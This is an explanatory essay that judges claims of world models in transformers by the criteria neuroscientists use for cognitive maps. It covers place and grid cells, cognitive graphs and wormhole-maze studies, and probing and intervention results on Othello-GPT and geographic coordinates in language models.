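# Judging world models in neural networks by the criteria for cognitive maps

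## Cognitive maps and the networks tested for them

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places, or other states, relate to one another. An animal that has one can use it to follow routes it has never taken before. The American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term in 1948 to explain how rats learn mazes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued ever since about what evidence would show that an animal has such a map rather than a store of learned routes and responses. In the past few years, researchers who study neural networks have faced much the same problem. They train a network on sequences of moves, in a board game or through a city's streets, and it learns to predict legal moves very well. It may have learned the layout that makes those moves legal, or only which moves to predict.

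Accurate predictions alone do not show whether a network has learned a map. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained networks on rides through Manhattan, written out as lists of turns. Their most accurate network gave a legal turn 99% of the time, but the street plan they reconstructed from its output looked little like Manhattan, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside a network of this kind and found an accurate map, along with faults in how the network located itself on it. They argue that a model's behaviour "underdetermines the mechanisms that produced it".

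The simplest alternative to a map is a lookup table, which returns answers only for the inputs it lists. Rules of thumb, which work on familiar data and break elsewhere, are in between. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, finds all three views in the debate over large language models: they retrieve memorised text, they apply many brittle heuristics, or they have something like the world models that people seem to use. "World model" has no agreed definition. Here it means an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the data, such as the position on a board or the taxi's current corner. Some authors also require the ability to simulate what an action would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that stronger idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality for trying out alternatives before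 acting. According to the same review, whether language models have such models is contested.

### Tolman's map and O'Keefe and Nadel's

The dominant account of learning in Tolman's day was stimulus–response theory. On this account, when a rat at a junction turns left and finds food, the link between what it sees and smells there and the left turn grows stronger. A route through a maze is a chain of such links. Tolman thought that some findings did not fit this theory. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) recounts that well-fed rats that explored a maze without reward still learned routes through it, and that rats could take shortcuts. Tolman inferred that learning sets up "something like a field map of the environment" in the rat's brain. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (Jeffery, 2024) calls this phrase unfortunate because it suggests a flat sheet. Biologists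 today use "cognitive map" in a more abstract sense, to mean a correspondence between neural activity and the world that lets operations on the activity yield correct inferences about the world, such as the shortest path from A to B.

*Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* (Bennett, 1996) gives Tolman's definition of a cognitive map as a representation of the routes, paths and environmental relationships that an animal uses to decide where to move. The map's essential feature was that it let the animal take a novel shortcut between two points. Some historians do not read Tolman's 1948 article as the revolt against behaviourism that textbooks describe. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that later psychology has badly distorted the article's meaning.

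Stimulus–response theorists replied with Clark Hull's view that an animal with long experience of a place learns a family of habits, different movements that begin from the same stimulus and end at the same goal. If one habit is blocked, the animal uses another. Reaching a goal by several routes therefore does not show that an animal has a map, or that a network trained on millions of routes has one.

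Thirty years after Tolman, the neuroscientist John O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel developed his loose idea into a theory. Their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* placed the map in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain already known for its role in memory. Their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), defines the map as a set of place representations connected by rules that represent the distances and directions among them. Two or three stimuli in a distinctive arrangement are enough to identify a place, and most places offer many such arrangements, so losing any one landmark has little effect. The animal derives the distances and directions from its own movements as it explores.

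They set this "locale" system against "taxon" systems, which support route learning. Some routes depend on guidance, as in "go to the light", and others on a fixed movement in response to a cue, as in "turn right 90° at the corner". O'Keefe and Nadel expected the two sorts of memory to behave differently:

| | Map (locale) | Route (taxon) |
|---|---|---|
| How learning proceeds | all at once, when the animal attends to a cue in a place | in small increments |
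| Similar items in different places | little interference | much interference |
| What the animal can do | move between places by any available route, including towards places out of sight | approach a cue, or make a set movement when it appears |

Only part of this applies to artificial networks. Gradual learning is no evidence against a map in an artificial network, because training changes the weights in small steps whatever the network ends up representing. The last row applies much better, because it concerns what the stored information can be used for.

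### Neurons that track position and direction

O'Keefe and Nadel had a candidate for the physical basis of their place representations. In 1971, O'Keefe and his student Jonathan Dostrovsky had reported recordings from the hippocampus of freely moving rats. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, they recorded at 76 positions, and at eight of them the electrodes responded fully only when the rat was in a particular part of the platform. O'Keefe called neurons with this response place cells. Each fires when the animal is in one part of an environment, known as the cell's place field. Jeffery notes that the fields stay in the same location whichever way the animal faces, and when landmarks are removed or the lighting changes. A single cell takes part in the maps of many environments, so the combination of active cells identifies a place.

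Each head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction, wherever it stands. Together the cells work as a compass, but indoors local landmarks set their preferred directions, not the Earth's magnetic field. If an experimenter rotates a prominent card on the wall of a familiar and otherwise symmetrical enclosure, the preferred directions rotate with the card.

Grid cells, reported in 2005, lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, one of the main inputs to the place cells. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Most authors call the pattern hexagonal because each firing field has six neighbours. The even spacing suggests that grid cells provide a measure of distance. O'Keefe shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Edvard and May-Britt Moser for the discovery of place cells and grid cells.

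All of this work relies on a distinction between two ways of describing a location. An egocentric, or self-centred, description locates things relative to the body, as in "the door is on my left", while an allocentric, or world-centred, description locates them relative to the surroundings. O'Keefe and Nadel explain the difference with a red and a blue ball on a billiard table. The red ball is to the left of the blue one from one side of the table and to the right from the other, though neither ball has moved with respect to the table. Sensory information is egocentric, while a map in O'Keefe and Nadel's sense is allocentric, so the brain must somehow convert egocentric information into allocentric information.

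Path integration is keeping track of position by adding one's own movements to a starting position. A rat that runs three metres east and then four metres north can sum the two displacements and head straight home, five metres roughly south-west, without seeing any landmarks. Small errors also add up, so the estimate drifts until something in the environment corrects it, as contact with a wall does for grid cells. Some researchers have proposed that grid cells are the brain's path integrator, though Jeffery thinks the process is probably more distributed.

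Path integration contributes to a cognitive map, but it can also produce behavior that looks like map use without one. An animal can run straight home along a route it has never taken just by keeping a running total of its movements. A network that reads a list of turns could in principle keep a similar total.

### Transformers, probes and interventions

Most of the networks tested are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words, moves in a game or compass directions, and is trained to predict the next one. Training compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights to make that token more probable. The network is not given a board or a street plan, and if it comes to represent one, it does so because that helps prediction.

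Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the internal arrangement in a way that most later work has adopted. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and then adds to:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer writes

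The stream at any depth is therefore the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Within a layer, attention heads move information from the streams of earlier tokens to the current token's stream, and another component then processes each stream separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. The vectors have hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. If a transformer stores its position on a map, the residual stream is the natural place to look for it.

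A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, z = Wh + b, where h is the activation vector and the probe learns W and b. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on random walks around a 4×4 grid, written as alternating place names and compass directions. Every walk used new random names, so memorising them didn't help. The training text never included grid coordinates, but linear probes could read a place's coordinates from the activations, and by layer 8 they accounted for about 93% of the variation in the coordinates.

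That result shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe separately, after the network, so a good score reflects a correlation between activations and a property and may have no bearing on the network's predictions. Belinkov reports work in which probes could learn to predict a property even though the network's training data made that property useless for its task. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on randomised labels and see how far its score drops; the scores of linear probes tend to drop further than those of more complex ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses, which they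 must then confirm with other methods, above all causal interventions.

An intervention is an edit to a network's activations that tests whether the output changes as predicted. Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations of all past direction tokens to zero, at one layer after another, while their network completed closed loops on the grid. On loops of four to twelve steps, performance was near zero when they made the edit in the early layers and perfect when they made it at layer 8 or later. Apparently, the network had combined the moves into a position by layer 8 and no longer used the direction tokens. Networks that the team trained to produce shortest paths still depended on those tokens through all 12 layers, which the team interprets as continuous path integration without a stable map.

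The result was different again for two-step loops that go there and back. The random-walk network completed these perfectly even with the directions erased from layer 2 onwards, because heads in layer 1 look up the second-to-last place. It can therefore complete these loops without using a map, even though it also has map-like coordinates. The main experiment also has a gap, because erasing the directions shows when the network no longer depends on them but does not alter the coordinates that the probe found. A stricter intervention would shift those coordinates to another square and check that the predicted moves become the ones legal there. Researchers have made this kind of edit on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello.

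Neuroscience has the same gap between showing that information is present and showing that it is used, although this parallel is an inference that neither Belinkov nor Sharkey and colleagues draw. A place cell's firing correlates with location, much as a probe's output does. Evidence of use has to come from interfering with the brain. *Rescaling of Distance Judgments With Geometric and Contextual Changes* cites findings that damage to the hippocampus impairs navigation to hidden goals in both rats and humans. A lesion is much less precise than an edit to chosen activations, since it removes everything the tissue did.

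### Four criteria

The oldest criterion is the ability to take novel shortcuts. An animal with a map can travel between two familiar places by a path it has never taken. Vector coding represents the direction and distance from one place to another, which would let an animal head for a goal it cannot see. Remapping occurs when a change in environment or context alters which neurons represent which places, and it suggests that the brain keeps different maps for different settings. A successor representation describes each state by how often other states are expected to follow it, with later visits counting for less, so two places on either side of a wall may have very different representations even though they are physically close.

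These criteria appeal to people who study networks because they concern the form of the stored information and what it makes possible, whereas a probe score mostly measures whether the information is present. Whittington and McCaffary (2022) show why form matters. If a brain or a network gives each location an arbitrary label, such as A, B or C, finding a route takes a search from neighbour to neighbour, and a new location needs a new label and new links. If it stores x and y coordinates instead, subtracting one pair from another gives the direction and distance at once, and adding a location requires no new labels or links. A linear probe can miss this difference. If each label has its own separate activation, the probe can learn the coordinates of every label in its training set and score perfectly, although the network stores no coordinates. Testing the probe on locations left out of its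 training would expose this, and so would testing whether the network can plot a course between them.

The criteria also apply outside physical space. Whittington and McCaffary treat a map as a graph, with states as points and possible transitions as links, so a family tree or a set of game positions can have a map just as a maze can. Networks offer better test conditions than animals do, because an experimenter can record from only a sample of a rat's neurons but can read and edit every activation in a transformer. Sharkey and colleagues describe this level of access as "simply not possible in biological systems".

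Animal researchers have long proposed simpler explanations for novel shortcuts, such as path integration. Bennett argued in 1996 that no experiment had yet ruled these out for any species, including humans. The same objections apply to a transformer that finds a new route, and it could have memorised many more routes from its training data.

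## What distinguishes a map from a lookup table

The term "lookup table" covers several kinds of store, some of which can be used to find new routes. For example, suppose a small town has 16 corners in a four-by-four grid, with 24 two-way streets joining neighbouring corners, which makes 48 directed steps. Each corner is labelled (column, row), counting from the south-west. A taxi driver could store knowledge of this town in at least four ways.

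A *history table* lists the legal next moves for every combination of starting corner and sequence of moves. A network could predict legal moves from this table alone, but the table is enormous. There are about 1.8 million legal histories of ten moves and about 230 billion of twenty, because each extra move multiplies the number by roughly 3.2.

A *place–goal table* gives the next step for every pair of corner and destination, which takes 16 corners × 15 destinations = 240 entries. The driver looks up a step, takes it and looks up the next. Suppose the person who compiled the table always went east or west first, then north or south.

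A *graph* lists the 48 directed steps and records only which corner leads to which. To find a route, the driver has to search outwards from the start until they reach the goal.

A *coordinate map* holds two numbers for each corner and a rule that a street joins any two corners one unit apart.

Now suppose that roadworks block the street between (2,2) and (3,2) in both directions.

| Store | Size | What must change | What it can still provide |
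|---|---|---|---|
| History table | 1.8 million entries for ten-move histories alone | about 345,000 of those entries | before correction, legal moves for histories that end at other corners |
| Place–goal table | 240 entries | 16 entries | before correction, working routes for 208 of the 240 journeys |
| Graph | 48 steps | 2 steps | after correction, a shortest route for every journey, by search |
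| Coordinate map | 32 numbers and a rule | no coordinates, but the rule needs an exception | straight-line direction and distance between any two corners, by subtraction |

Nothing in the history table links the 345,000 entries that need correcting after the roadworks, so each has to be corrected separately. The place–goal table is harder to tell from a map, because its entries for neighbouring destinations together list every street in town. That is enough information to work out the detours, but the driver would have to search the table as a graph rather than look up entries one at a time. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* makes a similar point about graphs of causes and effects. Such a graph is equivalent to a list of its local parts, but a search designed for graphs behaves differently from a search of the list, and damage affects the two differently.

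The coordinate map is better than the graph only in some situations. Without an exception for the roadworks, its rule leads the driver straight into them. But if the town demolishes some buildings and opens a straight path from (1,1) to (4,3), the driver can work out the heading directly from the coordinates, while the graph still contains only five-step routes along the streets.

### Cognitive graphs

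Some researchers think people's knowledge of places is closer to a cognitive graph, which Peer, Brunec and colleagues define in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* (2021) as a set of locations joined by paths, with no global coordinate system. They use "cognitive map" only for Euclidean representations, in which every location has coordinates in a single frame. Under the broader test of whether a representation can be used to find novel routes, a cognitive graph also counts as a map.

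Unlike a collection of learned routes, a cognitive graph records where routes meet, so a traveller can join part of one to part of another. A labelled graph also holds the rough length of each path and the angles at each junction. By adding these up along a path, a traveller can estimate the direction of a shortcut without using coordinates. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) found evidence for this kind of knowledge in people who had freely explored a new environment. The routes and detours they took most often were ones they had not travelled while learning, which rules out simple route memory. They also tended to choose the shortest of several paths with the same pattern of connections, which a graph without labels would not explain.

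In *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), Warren, Rothman and colleagues tested whether people's spatial knowledge is more like a labelled graph or a Euclidean map. Participants wore a headset and walked through a virtual hedge maze, 11 metres square, that contained a home base and eight objects. For 20 of the 39 participants, the maze had two invisible "wormholes". Anyone who walked into one came out 6 or 10 metres away in the maze, turned by 90°, and the views at the two ends matched so that nothing seemed to jump. Such a maze cannot be drawn on flat paper without crossing paths.

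Everyone learned to walk from home to each object along paths that avoided the wormholes. Half of each group then had to find routes between objects. For the other half, the hedges vanished once they reached a starting object, and they walked straight towards where they remembered the target to be. If people build a Euclidean map, the wormhole maze should be harder to learn, and shortcuts should head for the target's true position. If they learn only connections, shortcuts should scatter in all directions. If they learn a labelled graph, shortcuts near a wormhole should be off by about 45°, towards where the target would lie for someone who had come through it.

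People learned the wormhole maze about as quickly as the ordinary one. They took the short routes through the wormholes on 84% of trials, against 28% for the corresponding routes in the ordinary maze. Their shortcuts were off by an average of 37° in the predicted direction, compared with 4° in the ordinary maze, and nobody in the wormhole maze reported noticing anything odd. In a second experiment with 11 people, the error was 42°, and about two-thirds of the time people's shortcuts put the target on the wrong side of a neighbouring object. Individual shortcuts varied a lot in both mazes. Warren and colleagues point out that an imprecise Euclidean map could explain that variation, but not a consistent bias towards the wormholes. They concluded that people learn a labelled graph whose local measurements need not be consistent with one another.

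Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, dispute this. They built a labelled graph of the wormhole maze and computed the flat layout that best preserved its distances and angles. This map is badly distorted but Euclidean, and its predictions of people's shortcuts were not significantly worse than the graph's. The map has 82 free parameters and the graph has 162, so a standard criterion that penalises complexity strongly favoured the map. This seems to show that the wormhole data do not rule out every Euclidean map. It is weaker evidence that people have one, because the fitting procedure found two layouts and Baumann and Mallot reported the one that matched the walkers better, although it preserved the maze's measurements less well.

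In a simpler impossible space, people did appear to build a Euclidean map, though it was wrong. In *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026), 32 people explored two rooms that overlapped by a metre, and 32 others explored an ordinary version. The first group drew the rooms as nearly square and side by side, which would have fitted the building, and their pointing errors averaged 45°, compared with 17° for the second group. Peer and colleagues had suggested that people tend to represent small spaces with coordinates and large, divided ones with graphs, and that the same person may hold both kinds of representation. That would reconcile the two results, though nobody has tested it on these mazes.

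A neural network whose output implies an impossible street plan could still have a graph with poor labels and use it to find new routes, so geometric inconsistency does not by itself indicate a lookup table. These psychologists do not draw this inference.

### Treating equivalent histories alike

From (2,2), going east then north and going north then east both lead to (3,3), so the same moves are legal after either history. A driver who tracks position will automatically treat the two histories alike, but a history table has a separate entry for each, and one entry can be wrong while the other is right. This suggests that any system, however it stores its knowledge, should treat histories that end in the same state alike and distinguish histories that end in different states. The "state" is whatever about the present affects what can happen next. In this town, the 1.8 million ten-move histories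 reduce to 16 states.

Both halves of the principle are necessary. A system that predicted "any direction" after every history would satisfy the first half perfectly while having no information about the streets. Testing the second half requires looking more than one move ahead, because the 16 corners have only nine different sets of legal next moves. For example, before the roadworks, all four directions are open at both (2,2) and (3,2), but two moves west are possible only from (3,2). Vafa and colleagues based their measures for the Manhattan taxi networks on this principle.

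### How far a table can go

Even these tests are finite, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a lookup table, however well the questions are chosen. A large enough table can pass any finite test by listing every question the examiner might ask with the right answer beside it. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981, and philosophers now call it Blockhead. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, observe that the sceptical view of language models treats them as real-world approximations of Blockhead.

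In practice, size limits the argument, because no network has room for a complete history table of long taxi rides. But this excludes only the largest kind of table, since the place–goal table and the list of steps are small. A table also has no output for inputs it doesn't list, so researchers can test a network on inputs absent from its training. They need a particular table in mind when they do, because success on a new ride rules out a memorised list of rides but not a memorised list of streets.

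Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, set up a task that should be very hard to solve with only a list of links. Their graph is a star, with many arms of equal length leading out from a central node. They trained transformers on every link, in both directions, and on the correct first step from the centre towards the tips of 75% of the arms. They then gave the networks the tips of the remaining arms and tested whether they could produce the first step towards each one. A network with only a list of links would have to trace the arm back from its tip, one lookup after another, for as many as ten links. The team argues that learning to chain so many lookups without help at any intermediate step should take exponentially long. Yet the networks reached accuracies of up to 100% on the held-out arms, in graphs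 of up to 50,000 nodes.

The explanation lies in how the networks stored the links. In the lookup version, each node *u* has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. The score for *v* as the node after *u* is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

which is high only for pairs that share a link. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory, the matrix disappears and the score is simply Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v). The vectors themselves now have to carry the structure, and nodes a few links apart end up closer together than nodes far apart. In the trained networks, the vectors for the tip and the first node of an arm lay close together. Picking the first step had become a matter of choosing the neighbour of the centre that was nearest to the tip.

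The networks learned a geometry even though, by the team's estimate, they had room for the whole list of links. On small graphs, the same architecture could learn the list when the team froze the vectors. The list was also quicker to learn, forming within two training steps on a tiny star graph, while the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry appeared even when the team trained the networks only on single links, without any route-finding. So we can't conclude that a network has learned a table just because one would fit and be quicker to learn. The geometry is not necessarily a street plan, though. Closeness between vectors reflects the number of links between nodes, and retrieval from the vectors is approximate, whereas retrieval from a table is exact.

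### A definition based on the inside of the network

The team had to compare the vectors to find out which of these stores the networks used, because behaviour alone could not have shown it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) build this requirement into their definition of a world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Their example is a program that returns the next tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves so far. The program never makes a mistake, but they think it is unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

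The definition starts from a world whose true state is w. An observation process α turns that state into the network's input, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into internal activations. The network contains a world model if a simple readout g of those activations agrees with a simple description φ of the world:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For a taxi network, α represents the ride as a list of turns, φ gives the taxi's current corner, and g could be a linear probe. Both φ and g must be simple. A complicated enough g could compute the corner from the list of turns itself, so its success would reveal nothing about the network. The equation only has to hold approximately, and Li and colleagues accept that a network may combine a partial world model with rules of thumb.

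One of three further conditions that exclude trivial cases is that a world model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. This matters for language models because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough geography. It also matters for the grid town, though Li and colleagues do not discuss this. If the input gives the starting corner and a list of compass directions, the taxi's column is the starting column plus the number of moves east minus the number of moves west. This is a weighted sum of the input, which a linear probe can compute. Finding the taxi's coordinates inside such a network would therefore not show that the network had learned them.

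A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. Finding the taxi's position inside a network that researchers trained to report its position would be no surprise. The grid town passes this test when the network's task is to predict legal moves, because nine sets of moves cannot identify 16 corners. (The word has nothing to do here with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

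The *causal* condition requires the rest of the network to use the world model. In the strong version, which Li and colleagues call causally complete, the output depends on the activations only through the simplified state given by the readout. They expect this only in networks trained on artificial tasks, such as modular addition. The weaker version requires the model to determine some aspect of the output. Their example is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the writer was pleased. Researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that neuron's value, although the neuron did not determine the next character.

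Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so a world model in their sense need only represent the current state. They consider simulating actions important but defer it to later work, and they cite place cells and grid cells as biological examples of such world models.

This makes their definition weaker than that of a cognitive map. A taxi network could satisfy it by tracking the current corner and looking up the legal moves in a table with 16 rows. Such a network would have a world model that its predictions depend on, but it might hold no record of where each move leads. A driver needs that information to plan a route around the roadworks, so evidence that a network has it must come from tasks that require planning a route.

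## What probes and interventions show in Othello and geography

The best-known evidence for world models in transformers comes from an Othello task that involves no planning. Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black and white take turns placing a disc, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show its current colour.

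In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the eight-layer Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens stands for the square where a player put a disc. The network received no information about the board, the disc colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on about 140,000 championship games and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

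To test whether the network had memorised games, the team trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time. This rules out a stored list of games, but it is weaker evidence against stored positions because, as the team points out, different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

### Reading and editing the board

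Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might compute the board from it. The high error on the untrained network shows that these probes could not do this accurately, so training must have made the board easier to decode.

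The team concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this conclusion resulted from the probe's labels. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent. The same activations therefore mean "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, and a single weighted sum cannot correct for that change. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. A poor probe score may only mean that the researchers chose a different description from the network's. Although Nanda and colleagues do not make the comparison, the code is a little like an egocentric one because it depends on whose turn it is. However, A4 remains the same square for both players.

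Both teams then edited the network's internal representation of the board without changing the list of moves it received. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back unedited information. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

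| Edit | Average errors with no edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour by stepwise adjustment, on boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a colour by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the most informative because no legal game leads to them, so the network cannot have stored the right moves for them during training. Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to map which squares each prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. The network trained on championship games also depended on many other squares, which makes sense if it had learned some strategy.

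The board information is present and the network uses it, but not all of it counts as *learned* in the sense defined above. A square is occupied if its name appears in the move list, and a linear probe could compute that from the input. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer work out which squares are occupied, which is easier than working out the colours. After those heads, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time.

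Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Prior training on ordinary text sometimes slowed learning. To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard fitted linear mappings from one model's activations to another's and found cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match).

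They regard this resemblance between models as stronger evidence for a learned board than the probe results. It looks weaker to an outsider, because two models could resemble each other by sharing some other useful feature of the move lists. The models compared had also seen only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time. The study does show that more than one architecture can succeed at predicting legal moves.

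### Are local rules a rival to the board?

Many of the neurons that help the network represent the board and predict moves seem to follow simple rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation with a small decision tree, a sequence of up to four yes-or-no tests such as whether the opponent holds D1. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the team replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

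Some of these rules update the board. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron that Lin and colleagues discovered in 2024. It responds when a player has just moved at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This can be incorrect, because discs along a different line may have made A4 legal, in which case those three squares would not change. Other rules read the board by detecting patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square next to an opponent's disc with one's own disc beyond it.

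Most of the rules of thumb that Singh and colleagues identified in Othello-GPT seem to be part of how the network builds and reads a board, so their presence does not show that it lacks a model of the board. Othello's own rules are local, and any player, human or artificial, who decides from the board whether a move is legal has to check short lines of squares. Editing one square of the network's internal board changes all the moves that depend on that square. There would be no reason to expect this if the rules ran directly from the move list to the predictions, with each rule working out for itself the squares it needed. Singh and colleagues also found that trees supplied with the network's internal board did about as well as trees supplied with the true one.

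Late in the game, however, from about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This held even when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. As the board fills up, a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a crude check of an empty square's neighbours may be enough to find them. But edits to the network's internal board in the second half of the game also worked, cutting the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler check.

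The known rules also leave much unexplained. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a given square a legal move. For squares outside the central 16, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern applied, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons clearly contribute to the predictions their rules describe, but in most positions where the pattern applied, something else kept the move's probability up.

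### Coordinates for places and dates

Othello-GPT is a small network with an artificial task, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in Llama 2, a family of general language models that is now several generations old. They ran 39,585 place names through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. In the largest model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places outside their training set. The figure was 86% for places in the United States and 36% for sites in New York City, many of which are obscure.

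The same method worked for dates. Probes accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a model of causes and effects.

They pointed out that the problem of arbitrary labels could arise here too, with countries as the labels. If a model records only which country each place is in, a probe could still score well by learning one latitude and longitude per country and putting every French town in the middle of France.

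To test whether the models themselves hold the geometry, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. They scored each place by the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location, so a perfect score is 0 and guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was left out. For New York, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, close to guessing, when the borough was left out. The probe tended to put left-out countries in the right direction but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the models hold the geometry, since broader categories that cross national borders could produce the same pattern.

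### Control tasks

The use of randomised labels to check for memorisation comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word one random label, the same every time the word appeared, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe could have memorised nearly everything, even though its accuracy on the real task was almost the same as the first's.

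*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the method to geography with a control that shuffles the target values at random. For networks that track a changing state, the control in *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives each sequence the labels of another sequence. On parity, where the network tracks whether a running count is odd or even, the control probes scored 50% and the real ones almost 100%. One could run the same control on Othello by pairing each game with the boards from a different game.

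*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to these controls because the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. This objection is weaker for place names, most of which have one location. For Gurnee and Tegmark's result, the more important limit is that memorised labels help only when the same words reappear in the test, and their test places were new to the probe. Leaving out countries is therefore a better test of the country problem than shuffling the coordinates, which would reveal little about it.

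### Geometry from word counts

None of these controls shows that a coordinate code requires anything more than statistics about which words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that such statistics can be enough. They start from the assumption that two places appear together in text more often the closer they are, and that nothing else about their location matters:

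P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

P(i, j) is how often the two names occur near each other, P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs, and C is some function of distance. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn only from such counts. In effect, they build a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict, and keep its strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues show that, under their assumption, these patterns are waves across the map. The strongest waves vary slowly, for example from one coast to the other. A weighted sum of a few slow waves approximates a straight line, so a linear probe can recover longitude. With r waves, the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a two-dimensional map.

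The predictions fit well. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which only distance matters produced much the same main patterns as those found both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of a large language model. The theory also correctly predicts that the months form a circle.

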